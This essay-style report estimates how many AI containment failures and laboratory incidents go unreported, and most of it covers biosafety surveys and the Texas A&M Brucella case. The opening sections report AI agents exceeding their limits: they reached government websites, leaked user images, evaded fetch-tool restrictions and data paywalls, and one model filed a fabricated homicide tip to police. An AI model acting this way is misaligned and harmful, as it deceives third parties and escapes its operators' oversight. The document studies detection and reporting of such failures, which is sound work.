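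The next day, OpenAI said that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, and its chief executive described an "extensive and ongoing review" of how agents had used the internet during training and evaluation, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026). The same day, OpenAI said that agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, but it would not tell Reuters when the agents had posted them or whether the images identified real people. Two months after the Hugging Face disclosure, OpenAI was still trying to establish the extent of its agents' activity, according to two people briefed on the matter who are cited in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026).

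On 16 October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company rated two of them "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them.

OpenAI announced six incidents on 16 September and four on 16 October. These ten are not directly comparable with the nine failures in the table, because OpenAI used its own definition of an incident and some of the ten may be failed attempts. OpenAI was still finding serious cases three months after it started looking, so it would be unwise to treat any total from 2026 as final.

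### Anthropic's October report

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Anthropic's second, milder set of cases, which it groups into four kinds. Claude ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and evaded the limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government in the United States. Anthropic notified each affected agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders can't check whether any of these cases also appears in another list.

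The false police tip is the best documented of the escapes. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. At about 11.30 p.m. on 18 July, it came to a Philadelphia police page about a real unsolved homicide, made up an eyewitness account and submitted it. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), neither Anthropic nor the police knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later.

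Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

This is the most debatable entry in the table. The model had permission to be online. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. The table includes it because Anthropic classes it as a submission the model should not have made, so the model exceeded a limit that its operator intended but nobody had properly written down. Excluding it leaves eight failures instead of nine.

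### What brought the cases to light

Retrospective searches found five of the nine failures, all at Anthropic. Routine monitoring and alert staff found two: AISI's incident and the agents' first route to the internet at OpenAI. Hugging Face found one, and the Medicare case could be credited to either OpenAI's review or outside researchers. If the Hugging Face case were credited to OpenAI's alert of 19 July instead, the total for monitoring would rise to three, and no discovery could be credited to outsiders with certainty.

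These figures can't be read as success rates, because more than half the cases come from one company, which searched an unusually large archive and published the results. The record also probably understates how much monitoring catches, because a search of old transcripts starts with whatever live monitoring missed, while a failure that monitoring stops within minutes may never become public.

Monitoring was also weaker in these tests than it is in ordinary use. OpenAI says the guardrails on its released products would have identified the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. Anthropic found that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model on general release, would have blocked the three incidents it reported in July. Both companies had turned such protections off for the tests. It is therefore risky to assume that the share of escapes detected during evaluations matches the share of AI incidents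 detected elsewhere.

The mix of recorded events should change. Since July, Anthropic has installed a classifier that monitors its internal evaluations live, blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. If it works, some events that would have been containment failures in the spring will be recorded as failed attempts, which this count excludes. A lower total next year could reflect better containment or fewer people searching.

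The affected parties contributed little to the discovery of these escapes. Hugging Face detected its intruder, but the two companies that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and the police had a false tip in their records for more than two months. PyPI and the software maintainer in the British case stopped something harmful without learning where it came from. An operator that waits for complaints will therefore hear about only some of its failures, and may hear of them as attacks by an unknown intruder.

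OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's review, the only clear case of one company's disclosure leading another to look for incidents. AISI's alert came from its own monitoring. OpenAI's wider review grew out of its own incident and, according to Reuters' sources, was already accelerating before Anthropic published. Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July led OpenAI to ask about its own data, but OpenAI's alert three days later started the investigation of its agents. OpenAI may have prompted Anthropic a second time, because Anthropic found the police tip three days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had been on government websites. However, Anthropic may have been going through those logs anyway.

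OpenAI's announcement led directly to the discovery of three of the nine failures, and a fourth came to light because Anthropic was preparing for an outside review of those three. The announcement itself followed an intrusion that Hugging Face happened to notice. The nine discoveries are therefore far from independent of one another, which matters for any method that estimates a hidden total by comparing separate lists.

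## What share of laboratory incidents gets reported

Roughly 60 per cent of laboratory workers who remember an accident say they reported it, and the one study that checked such answers against official files found a slightly lower share. By those figures, there are a little under twice as many noticed accidents as recorded ones. Counts that rely on published papers miss far more, and none of these figures includes accidents that nobody noticed. The studies here measure different steps between an incident and the public record, and none follows a set of laboratory incidents through every step.

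### Infections that never reached a journal

In 1950 the microbiologists Sulkin and Pike sent a questionnaire to 5,000 laboratories in the United States, asking about unreported infections. Slightly more than half replied. Sulkin and Pike kept adding cases, and by 1978 the collection held 4,079 infections, 168 of them fatal.

*A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* (Siengsanan-Lamont and Blacksell, 2018) reports Pike's calculation that 64 per cent of the 3,921 laboratory infections collected by the mid-1970s had appeared in print. It gives the number published as 2,465, but that would be 63 per cent and appears to be Pike's count of American cases, so the percentage is safer to use.

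Multiplying the number of published infections by about 1.6 (1/0.64) gives the number of known infections. An infection counts as known if somebody remembered it, connected it with the laboratory and was willing to tell Sulkin or Pike. An infection that a technician mistook for flu is in neither number. The 64 per cent therefore measures publication, the last part of the reporting share p, but not detection.

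The 64 per cent figure is probably too high even as a measure of publication, because published cases are easy to find and finding unpublished ones depends on someone replying. If, to simplify, every unpublished case came from the 1950 questionnaire, and the laboratories that did not reply had as many as those that did, there would be 72 unpublished infections, not 36, for every 64 published. The published share would fall to 47 per cent and the multiplier would rise to 2.1. But the laboratories that did not reply may have had no unpublished cases, in which case the multiplier would stay at 1.6. Siengsanan-Lamont and Blacksell add that Pike's cases came mostly from research and animal laboratories, so the figure may not apply to hospital laboratories.

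Many replies to such surveys must have come from memory. *Biological Safety in the Animal Laboratory* (Phillips and Jemski, 1963) describes a survey of 102 laboratories in 18 countries that collected reports of 426 infections over about ten years. Seventy-three of the laboratories kept no written record of infections, and 92 kept no record of accidents. Twelve laboratories acknowledged having had infections but did not list them.

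Stuart Blacksell and colleagues compiled the largest recent collection of incidents by searching the literature for 2000 to 2021. They found 309 incidents, eight of them fatal, involving 51 pathogens, according to the 2026 review *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*. The virologist Wain-Hobson reports in *Lab Acquired Infections* that 79 per cent of the incidents came from North America, 9 per cent from Europe and 7 per cent from Asia. He argues that Europe cannot have only a ninth as many microbiologists as the United States, and suspects "massive underreporting" in Europe.

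Part of the imbalance may also exist because a network that monitors food poisoning happened to pick up laboratory cases. Half of the 309 were infections with one type of *Salmonella*, and American health officials traced two outbreaks of it, of 109 and 41 cases, to teaching and clinical laboratories. They found the larger outbreak through that network. If the review counted both outbreaks, removing them cuts North America's lead over Europe from about 9:1 to between 3:1 and 4:1.

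A Belgian survey better supports Wain-Hobson's suspicion. In *Laboratory-Acquired Infections in Belgium (2007-2012)*, Willemarck, Van Vaerenbergh and colleagues (2015) invited 206 institutions to complete an anonymous online questionnaire, and 119 did. They also invited 873 employees at 26 selected institutions, and 417 answered. Siengsanan-Lamont and Blacksell report that the survey found 94 infections, while Willemarck's slides list at most 80 by organism.

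The worldwide literature review found about 28 cases in all of Europe over 22 years. The anonymous survey found roughly three times as many infections in Belgium alone over about five years. Even if all 28 European cases had been Belgian and from the years the survey covered, the published share would be only about 35 per cent and the multiplier about 3. The real multiplier for Belgium must be much higher.

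Some of the Belgian infections may not belong in the count. Respondents regarded only 44 per cent as proven to be work-related, which would leave between 35 and 41. Because the answers were anonymous, two safety officers at one institution could also have described the same infection, and no one could have matched their answers. The Belgian figures also can't show what share of infections was reported to the authorities, because Belgium had no systematic reporting of such incidents to compare them with.

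Most of the world doesn't even have a survey. Siengsanan-Lamont and Blacksell found only 27 published reports of laboratory-acquired infections in the Asia-Pacific region between 1982 and 2016. Twenty-one came from five rich economies: Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan. Two came from China and two from India. The search covered only English-language sources, and some countries have few laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, but two reports from India in 35 years are very unlikely to be close to the true number.

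The most extreme figure comes from Manheim and Lewis, who found three of 71 events in the medical literature, a published share of 4 per cent and a multiplier of about 24. The 71 include deliberate attacks, infected cattle and missing specimens, which a medical journal would have little reason to describe. The multiplier is a good reason not to count accidents from journals alone, but it is a poor estimate of how many infections among workers go unpublished.

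### Checking workers' memories against the files

The cleanest measurement of the reporting share comes from a Brazilian institute that breeds and supplies laboratory animals. In *Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals*, Lessa, Succi and da Silva (2025) asked staff in 2020 about their accidents at work, then looked for those accidents in the official reports for 2014 to 2019. Of the 134 workers they invited, 53 took part and described 29 accidents from that period. The workers said they had reported 18 of these, but the official reports contained 16.

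Thirteen of the 29 accidents, or 44.8 per cent, were missing from the official record, which gives a reporting share of 55 per cent and a multiplier of 1.8.

Because the sample has only 29 accidents, the estimate is imprecise. A standard 95 per cent interval for the reporting share runs from about 38 to 72 per cent, which puts the multiplier between 1.4 and 2.7. That interval reflects only chance and doesn't account for the 81 workers who did not take part. People with a grievance about an unreported accident might have been more likely to respond, and people who had broken a rule might have been less likely to.

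The institute's files allow a rough check on this. They held 45 accident reports for the period. The participants made up 40 per cent of the workers and accounted for 16 of the reports (36 per cent), so their recorded accidents seem roughly in proportion to their numbers. If their unrecorded accidents were also typical, the full staff of 134 would have had about 73 accidents. The 45 reports would be 61 per cent of them, for a multiplier of 1.6. The check assumes a stable workforce and can't show whether non-participants left a larger share of their accidents unreported, but the two methods give roughly similar results.

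Memory is a harder problem because some workers had to recall events from six years earlier, and people forget minor injuries sooner than serious ones. Minor accidents were also less likely to be reported, so workers probably forgot more unreported accidents than reported ones, which would put the true reporting share below 55 per cent.

The type of accident made a large difference. Workers remembered nine bites and scratches, of which the files contained two, a multiplier of 4.5. They remembered 20 other accidents, of which the files contained 14, a multiplier of 1.4. The study covered all work accidents, including falls and crushed fingers, but a bite or scratch from a research animal is a classic way to catch an infection. The overall multiplier of 1.8 may therefore be too low for correcting a count of possible exposures.

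Even fatal accidents can go unrecorded. Lessa and colleagues cite a study of the Brazilian city of Palmas in which between 29 and 73 per cent of fatal work accidents were missing, depending on the official database. They also cite hospital studies in which health workers in Portugal didn't report 45 per cent of accidents and doctors in France didn't report 70 per cent.

The Kenyan evidence gives a similar figure but is a looser measure of reporting. For *Quantifying the magnitude of hazardous incidents among laboratory staff in Kenya*, Burmen and Osoga (2015) surveyed 116 laboratory staff from 108 health facilities during a biosafety training programme. Eighty-nine had experienced a total of 127 incidents, mostly spills and injuries from sharp objects. Of those 89, 56 (63 per cent) said they had reported theirs, which gives a multiplier of 1.6.

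This is a share of people, but the formula uses a share of incidents. If each of the 56 people who reported did so for only one incident, the share of incidents would be 56 out of 127, or 44 per cent. If they reported all their incidents, and the 33 colleagues who reported nothing had one incident each, it would be 94 out of 127, or 74 per cent. The multiplier could therefore be from about 1.4 to 2.3, before allowing for chance.

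It is also unclear what these workers meant by "reported". Only 25 of the 116 came from facilities that had a system for reporting exposures, so at least 31 of the 56 who said they had reported worked somewhere without one. They may have just told a supervisor, and their incidents may never have been recorded. Burmen and Osoga did not check the answers against records. A check of the Brazilian workers' answers showed that they had slightly overstated how much they reported. If the Kenyan staff overstated it by the same proportion, their share would drop from 63 to 56 per cent, almost exactly the Brazilian result. That adjustment is based on two accidents, so it shows only that the two shares could easily be the same.

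As in Brazil, workers were more likely to report the more alarming injuries. The odds that they reported an injury were about three times as high if a sharp object caused it.

### What mandatory systems catch

Canada legally requires laboratories to report incidents, which should push the reporting share towards 1. Its surveillance system received reports of the 322 exposure incidents and nine infections from 2016 to 2021 already described. Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, extend the record to the end of 2022, with 361 exposure incidents affecting 781 people. They acknowledge that the system "has not been able to establish the extent of under-reporting". Inspectors compare a laboratory's internal log with its official reports, but this can only catch incidents that somebody wrote down.

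The Canadian figures give some indirect evidence of underreporting. Reported exposure incidents rose from 42 in 2017 to 93 in 2018, then fell to 61. Balbontin and colleagues do not know whether laboratories had more accidents in 2018 or reported more of them. If the real rate of accidents per licence was the same in both years, laboratories reported at most half of their incidents in 2017, and the multiplier for that year is at least 2. But chance, or poor practice in one region, could also have produced the peak.

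The differences between sectors are even larger. Tran and colleagues give average yearly rates for 2016 to 2023 of 165 incidents per 1,000 licences in government public health laboratories, 107 each in universities and hospitals, and 11.5 in private companies. Companies may well handle fewer dangerous organisms per licence, or handle them more carefully. But it would be surprising if they were nine times safer than universities, and differences in reporting are an obvious possible explanation for part of the gap.

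El Jaouhari and colleagues explain that Canadian laboratories also do not have to report exposures to a patient's blood or another original sample, although the authorities recommend it. A technician infected by a patient's blood sample can therefore be missing from the Canadian total even if no one broke the law.

The United States requires reports for "select agents", a list of organisms and toxins that pose a severe threat to health. Over one seven-year period, laboratories in this programme reported 11 infections among about 10,000 workers a year, or about 16 infections per 100,000 workers a year. A co-author of the government analysis called it "a success story", according to The Scientist's *Dude, Where's My SARS?*.

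Surveys of British clinical laboratories in 1994 and 1995 found 16.2 infections per 100,000, almost the same rate as in the American select agent programme, but a survey of laboratory supervisors in Utah, covering 1978 to 1982, found 300 per 100,000. Neither comparison can show how many infections the American programme missed, because clinical laboratories handle different organisms from select agent laboratories and safety improved between the Utah survey and the British ones. The British rate does make it plausible that the programme's low rate is mostly real.

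Audits provide better evidence of a gap. Some research requires killing a pathogen before moving it to a less secure laboratory, and an incident occurs when the treatment fails and live organisms are sent out. The select agent programme counted ten such failures from 2003 to 2015. According to the supplementary material for *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (Klotz, 2019), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found another 11 that the programme had not initially identified. The programme had therefore identified at most 10 of 21, or 48 per cent, so the multiplier is at least 2.1.

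This is one of the few laboratory figures that bear on whether failures are recognised. The programme's forms did not ask laboratories to identify failures of this sort, so a report could reach the regulator without anyone having classified the failure correctly. Other failures went unnoticed altogether. Over 12 years, a Defense Department laboratory sent live anthrax bacteria to almost 200 laboratories, believing it had killed the bacteria.

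Some of the remaining difference between American records comes from how they define a reportable incident. If a worker in full protective equipment drops a flask in a high-containment laboratory, the select agent programme does not require a report. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, does require one if the organism is genetically engineered. The 749 incidents that laboratories reported to the select agent programme from 2009 to 2015 therefore exclude many spills that did not have to be reported, and a multiplier for underreporting should not count those spills.

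But the lists also differ on events that do qualify. Manheim and Lewis compared the select agent reports with documents that a campaign group, the Sunshine Project, had obtained through freedom of information requests. Many of the events in those documents were missing from the official reports for the same years, as were several American events that had already become public in other ways.

### Infections that nobody noticed

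The evidence so far starts from accidents or illnesses that someone knew about. To find out how many were missed, researchers can start from infections and check whether anyone noticed the exposure that caused each one.

Most laboratory infections had no known cause. In Sulkin and Pike's survey, a cause was known for between 16 and 20 per cent of infections. Phillips and Jemski report similar figures from other sources, including Fort Detrick, the US Army's biological research centre. Routine safety reports there gave a cause for 30 per cent of infections, and exhaustive investigation raised the share to only 35 per cent. Investigators could, however, always find the cause of a mechanical or chemical injury that kept someone off work.

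The likely reason is that many exposures are invisible. In the 1950s, researchers measured the air around people doing ordinary laboratory tasks and found that most common techniques sometimes released airborne particles carrying microbes. In at least one study, the particles were small enough to reach the lungs. A worker who breathes in bacteria while opening a screw-capped bottle has no accident to report. If the Fort Detrick figure is typical, a perfect register of noticed accidents would contain about a third of the events that infected people, and the count of those events would have to be multiplied by 2.9 to include the rest.

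More recent figures are similar. In the Belgian survey, the route of infection was unknown in 73 per cent of cases. In Canada, staff recognised the exposure at the time in only four of the nine infections. This gives a combined detection and recognition share of 44 per cent and a multiplier of about 2.3.

The Canadian cases also allow a rough guess at the number of unnoticed exposures that did no harm. The five unrecognised exposures were discovered only because the workers fell ill, so one that caused no illness would not have been recorded. If staff immediately noticed the 313 recorded exposures that caused no infection, then 317 recognised exposures produced four infections. If unrecognised exposures are equally likely to infect someone, the five infections they caused imply about 396 of them. The true total would then be about 713 exposures, compared with the 322 on record.

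That assumption could be wrong in either direction. Three of the four workers who recognised their exposure received preventive treatment, which should lower the infection rate among recognised exposures and make 396 too high. Exposures that nobody notices may be milder on average and less likely to cause infection, which would make 396 too low. Chance is at least as big a concern, because there are only nine cases. The 95 per cent interval around 44 per cent runs from about 19 to 73 per cent, which gives multipliers between 1.4 and 5.3.

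Routine medical tests are better at finding hidden infections, because they don't depend on anyone feeling ill. Klotz obtained 123 reports to the NIH from laboratories at the second-highest containment level, covering 128 incidents, nearly all between 2004 and 2017. He identified 11 infections that were at first undetected or unreported. Five of the infected people had fallen ill. Three had caught tularaemia, a bacterial disease, from a stock they believed to be a weakened vaccine strain, and one was a student who had grazed her finger with a needle and thought the injury too minor to mention.

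The other six were found only through tests. Three workers had raised levels of antibodies to the bacterium that causes Q fever, and three tested positive for tuberculosis. None of them had reported an accident, although one later remembered a power cut during an experiment.

Some of the six may not have caught their infections at work. The university involved in the Q fever cases denied that the antibodies were evidence of laboratory infection, but it had not investigated thoroughly, and Klotz thinks it would be highly unusual for three people researching this bacterium to have caught it anywhere else. According to two of the tuberculosis reports, the worker may have been infected outside the laboratory. Testing healthy people also produces false positives, and Klotz left out another positive tuberculosis test because a second laboratory could not reproduce it.

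Klotz wants to use these reports to estimate how often an incident leads to a hidden infection. The raw ratio, 11 in 128 or about 9 per cent, is hard to trust because laboratories reported to the NIH only sporadically for years. Klotz argues that this should barely affect the proportion of incidents caused by human error, since missing reports reduce the human-error count and the total by the same factor. That seems reasonable for human error but not for infections, because a laboratory is surely more likely to file a report when a worker tests positive than when someone drops a plate. The 9 per cent is therefore probably too high as a rate per incident. The count of 11 is probably too low, because it includes only the hidden infections that eventually came to light.

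Larger numbers are available from the medical literature, which includes symptomless infections found by blood tests. Published reports from 1979 to 2015 describe roughly 2,380 laboratory infections with symptoms and 854 without, so a count of only the sick workers would have to be multiplied by about 1.4 to reach the total. The multiplier varies widely with the organism. It is 2.4 for Q fever, where 195 workers had symptoms and 267 did not, and below 1.1 for *Brucella*, a genus of bacteria that often infects laboratory staff.

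These figures depend on whose blood was tested. Few laboratories test healthy staff unless there has been an outbreak, so the published count of symptomless infections is almost certainly incomplete. At one factory making *Brucella* vaccine, about 20 workers were infected, roughly a quarter of them without symptoms. Only five of the 20 could recall an exposure, so the detection share for exposures was about 25 per cent and the multiplier about 4, even though most of the infected workers had become ill.

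However, a known infection doesn't always mean that others went undetected. After two hospital microbiologists caught *Brucella*, blood tests indicated that none of the 146 colleagues potentially exposed to the same samples was infected.

### Which multipliers can be combined

The shares that convert most directly into multipliers correct for different losses.

| Evidence | Share | Multiplier | What it corrects for |
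|---|---|---|---|
| Pike's collection: infections in print | 64% | 1.6 | Known infections that nobody published |
| Kenya: staff who said they reported | 63% | 1.6 | Noticed incidents that staff kept to themselves |
| Brazil: accidents found in official files | 55% | 1.8 | Noticed accidents missing from the files |
| US auditors: failures already identified | 48% at most | 2.1 or more | Incidents the regulator had not identified |
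| Canada: exposures recognised at the time | 44% | 2.3 | Exposures that nobody recognised |
| Fort Detrick: infections with a known cause | 35% | 2.9 | Exposures that nobody could trace |

The Brazilian and Kenyan multipliers should not be multiplied together, because both correct for silence about accidents that workers had noticed. The Canadian and Fort Detrick figures also overlap. A combined estimate needs one figure for noticing and recognising an exposure and another for reporting it. Taking 44 per cent from Canada and 55 per cent from Brazil gives

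0.44 × 0.55 ≈ 0.24

and a multiplier of about 4.1. For every possible exposure in an official file, on this reckoning, there would be about three more outside it. Moving from the official file to the medical literature would raise the multiplier again, by an amount that the Belgian comparison suggests could be large.

The figure of 4 combines data on infections in Canadian laboratories with data on all kinds of accidents at a Brazilian animal facility, which is the kind of transfer Gibbons and colleagues warn against. The samples are also small. The low ends of both intervals give a multiplier of about 14, and the high ends give about 1.9. Both samples are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction by that much, so the plausible range is narrower, but it is still too wide to describe the multiplier more precisely than "several".

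Better surveys of the usual type would narrow only part of this range. Even if everyone responded and remembered perfectly, a questionnaire would count only what workers noticed. It could settle the 55 per cent figure, but the 44 per cent figure, which rests on nine infections, would stay as uncertain as before. The 1.6 to 1.8 that surveys support is therefore close to a minimum for the true gap. Narrowing the rest would require regularly testing people who feel well and have nothing to report.

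## Why people and institutions do not report

An incident can go unreported because nobody recognised it as one, because the person who saw it kept quiet, or because that person's employer did. The first cause lowers the recognition share r in the formula, and the other two lower the reporting share p.

Incidents go unreported when nobody recognises them, when staff don't tell their employer, or when the employer doesn't tell a regulator, and these problems need different remedies. Suppose staff tell their employer about 60 of the 100 incidents they recognise, and the employer passes 30 of those to a regulator. If reassurance led staff to report all 100 but the employer still forwarded only half, the regulator's total would rise only to 50. Neither reassurance nor the threat of a fine will produce reports of incidents that nobody recognised.

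### Events that nobody recognises

*Evaluating incident learning systems and safety culture in two radiation oncology departments* reports a survey in which 46 of 94 hospital radiotherapy staff had filed no incident report in the previous six months. Of these, 34 said they had not noticed any error or near miss, five had told a team leader who filed the report, and only one chose not to report. Some of the 34 presumably had nothing to notice, so the survey can't show how many incidents staff missed, but it does show that staff who file no reports are not necessarily hiding incidents.

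The OpenAI staff who handled the 27 June alert understood much of what the agents were doing but did not treat it as a containment failure. Legal definitions may not help people in that position. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has already happened, such as a death or serious damage to property. California's law, whose definition New York adopted, covers loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception. An engineer who looked up these definitions could reasonably conclude that a sandbox escape with no victim was not an incident.

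Automated monitoring doesn't remove the need for human judgement. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38 per cent of incidents.

### What keeps a worker quiet

The most detailed figures come from health workers. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses*, surveyed nurses at a Chinese infectious disease hospital and found 232 who had left at least one exposure unreported in the past year. *Needlestick and Sharp Injury Among Dental Instrument Reprocessing Personnel* covers Chinese staff who clean dental instruments, 54 of whom had been injured and had not reported it. In the Brazilian study of laboratory animal workers, only 14 people answered the question about why they had not reported. A dash in the table means that no figure is available, not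 that nobody gave that reason.

| Reason for not reporting | Nurses (232) | Dental staff (54) | Laboratory animal workers (14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of blame | 45% | – | – |
| Too busy | – | 52% | – |
| Process too long or complicated | 38% | 39% | 7% |
| Event seemed minor or low-risk | 22% | 41% | 57% |
| No known channel or procedure | 12.5% (as main reason) | – | 14% |

The nurses and dental staff could give several reasons, so their percentages don't add up to 100.

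Fear of blame tops the nurses' list of reasons but does not appear on the Brazilian one, although two of the 14 Brazilian workers said they were unwilling to report. The way the surveys were run may explain part of this difference. Tang and colleagues collected no names. The Brazilian researchers included staff of the occupational health office that should have received the missing reports, so workers may have been reluctant to admit fear to them. With only 14 answers, the difference could also be chance.

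People who dismiss an accident as trivial are partly misjudging the risk. Lessa and colleagues suggest that staff treat bites and scratches on the spot, and that if a wound needs no stitches, they neither see a doctor nor report it. But whether a wound needs stitches has little to do with the risk of infection. Nurses seem to have judged risk by the patient. Among those who reported every exposure, 31 per cent knew that the patient in their most recent exposure carried a blood-borne infection, compared with 18 per cent of those who had left an exposure unreported. But nearly half of this second group did not know the patient's status at the time, so nurses who decided that the risk was negligible were often guessing.

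Many people who don't report an incident have reported one before. The 232 nurses had 510 exposures in total and reported 137. Some may have been discouraged by the response to an earlier report, or by the lack of one. In *Understanding Needlestick Injuries Among Estonian Nurses*, some respondents said they had reported once, seen no action and not reported again. Others felt ashamed or had no protocol that specified whom to inform.

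Staff who know the reporting procedure are more likely to report. Nurses with only a vague idea of it, or none, were 56 per cent more likely to have left an exposure unreported. Nurses without permanent contracts were 30 per cent more likely to have done so. Among the dental staff, 90 per cent of those with training reported their injuries, compared with 65 per cent of those without. These figures don't prove that training causes reporting, since careful hospitals may have more of both.

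It is hard to say how far these percentages apply to AI engineers. A nurse who reports a needle injury can get tests and treatment, whereas an engineer who reports an escape mostly gets extra work, which would make engineers less likely to report. But an engineer can blame the model. *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories*, 2007 testimony to Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a general belief that an infected laboratory worker is almost always at fault. It's not obvious that AI companies think the same way about whoever was running the test.

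### Texas A&M

At Texas A&M University, the infected worker told her employer and the employer told nobody. *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007) gives the fullest account.

On 9 February 2006 a researcher helped with an experiment that turned *Brucella* into an airborne mist, and cleaned the chamber afterwards. She was an expert on tuberculosis but had no training in *Brucella*. Her loose safety glasses were adequate for tuberculosis, but *Brucella* can enter through the eyes, and investigators concluded that it had. Nobody noticed at the time. Inspectors from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which regulates select agents, recorded 47 shortcomings during a routine visit 13 days later but missed the exposure.

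The researcher fell ill more than six weeks after the experiment, and her doctor first suspected flu. She later remembered the experiment, and a state laboratory confirmed brucellosis on 16 April. She told the university, which should then have reported the infection to the CDC but did not do so for a year. It also failed to report blood tests suggesting that several other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever.

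In November 2006, GAO investigators visited and asked whether any worker had been exposed to a select agent. All the key officials who knew about the incidents were at the meeting, and they disclosed none of them.

The university reported the infection in April 2007 under pressure from the Sunshine Project, the campaign group whose documents Manheim and Lewis later used. CIDRAP's *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab* says the group was reviewing laboratories that hoped to host a new national biodefence facility. The GAO testimony says the group obtained the university's records under the federal Freedom of Information Act, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research* says it used Texas law, which seems more likely for a state university.

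On 20 April the CDC stopped *Brucella* work in the laboratory involved and all experiments on campus that made select agents airborne. On 30 June it extended the order to all work with select agents, the first time it had done this to a whole institution. It then sent 18 investigators. CIDRAP's *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007) lists what they found, including unapproved *Brucella* experiments, three missing vials and at least seven cases in which unapproved people had access to select agents.

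In February 2008, Texas A&M agreed to pay $1 million, the largest fine of its kind at the time. CIDRAP's *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008) reports that the university's new president had proposed the sum so that research could resume sooner. The fine could have exceeded $6 million, because the rules allowed $500,000 per violation and officials counted more than a dozen violations.

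The university's motive is less certain than the sequence of events suggests. Officials said they had thought they had to report only confirmed illnesses, not every exposure. That might explain the Q fever cases but not the *Brucella* case, which was a confirmed illness. Officials gave no reason for that delay, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Texas A&M under Investigation for Missing Disease Reports*. Incompetence probably played some part, because the biosafety officer had no training in biosafety and didn't know his duties as deputy to the official responsible for select agents, but it doesn't explain the silence in November well. The university was competing for a federal facility and had an obvious reason to avoid bad news, but that doesn't prove it stayed silent for that reason.

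### How a penalty can work both ways

An institution that knows about an incident can compare two costs. Let R be the cost of reporting it, including inspections, suspended work and bad press. Let q be the chance that outsiders find out anyway, and F the extra penalty for having hidden it. Reporting is cheaper when

R < q × (R + F), or equivalently F > R × (1 − q)/q

If outsiders would discover half of all hidden incidents, F only has to exceed R, but if they would discover one in ten, F has to be more than nine times R. So a regulator that treats honest reports harshly needs very large penalties for concealment.

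After the Texas A&M case, an administrator elsewhere might conclude that hiding an infection is ruinous, or that attracting the CDC's attention is. The CDC suspended research at the university over safety violations as well as the failure to report an infection, and it found many of the violations only because the eventual report led it to look. The fine probably wasn't what harmed the university most. The suspended work accounted for about 1 per cent of its $570 million annual research spending, so nearly eight months of suspension held up more than $3 million of research. The Sunshine Project's director thought the publicity did the most harm.

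An institution can also avoid both problems by not learning of incidents. After the case became public, Texas A&M began reporting every raised antibody level among its workers. It then told the CDC that, in its opinion, an exposure had occurred only once someone showed symptoms, and it stopped reporting positive blood tests on their own. CDC officials disagreed. Only about half of people infected with the Q fever bacterium fall ill, so the university's definition would leave roughly half of those infections out of the record without anyone concealing a case. An AI developer that never searches its old transcripts could similarly leave containment failures unrecorded without concealing any.

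Some institutions worry that reporting will lead to punishment or damage their reputation. HHS OIG's *Entities' Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018), by the inspector general of the US health department, surveyed 21 institutions registered to hold select agents. Eight named fear of negative consequences as an actual or potential obstacle to reporting. Five mentioned punishment and four mentioned damage to their reputation. Three institutions called the process burdensome. One comment was that the official form makes an ordinary laboratory exposure look like a crime by grouping accidental releases with thefts and losses.

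The survey found no evidence that any of the 21 institutions was underreporting. This is weak reassurance because the finding was based on CDC inspection records, and CDC inspectors had missed the Texas infection. The institutions were also answering questions from the office that can fine them.

The Texas penalty evidently did not stop laboratories across the country from reporting. According to CIDRAP's *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* (2013), the CDC received 16 reports of thefts, losses and releases in 2004 and 269 in 2010. CDC officials attributed the increase to better outreach, including guidance issued in early 2008, at about the same time as the fine. About half of the reports came from unregistered laboratories, mostly diagnostic ones that had come across a select agent by accident. The penalty may therefore have encouraged reporting, discouraged it slightly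 or made no difference.

### What AI companies tell investors

Public companies in the United States must tell investors in their filings about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested how well these filings cover AI incidents. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Two language models sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk, and people checked samples of the results. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event, so the researchers could see whether it had warned of that type of risk.

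| Did the filings mention this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |
| Both before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |

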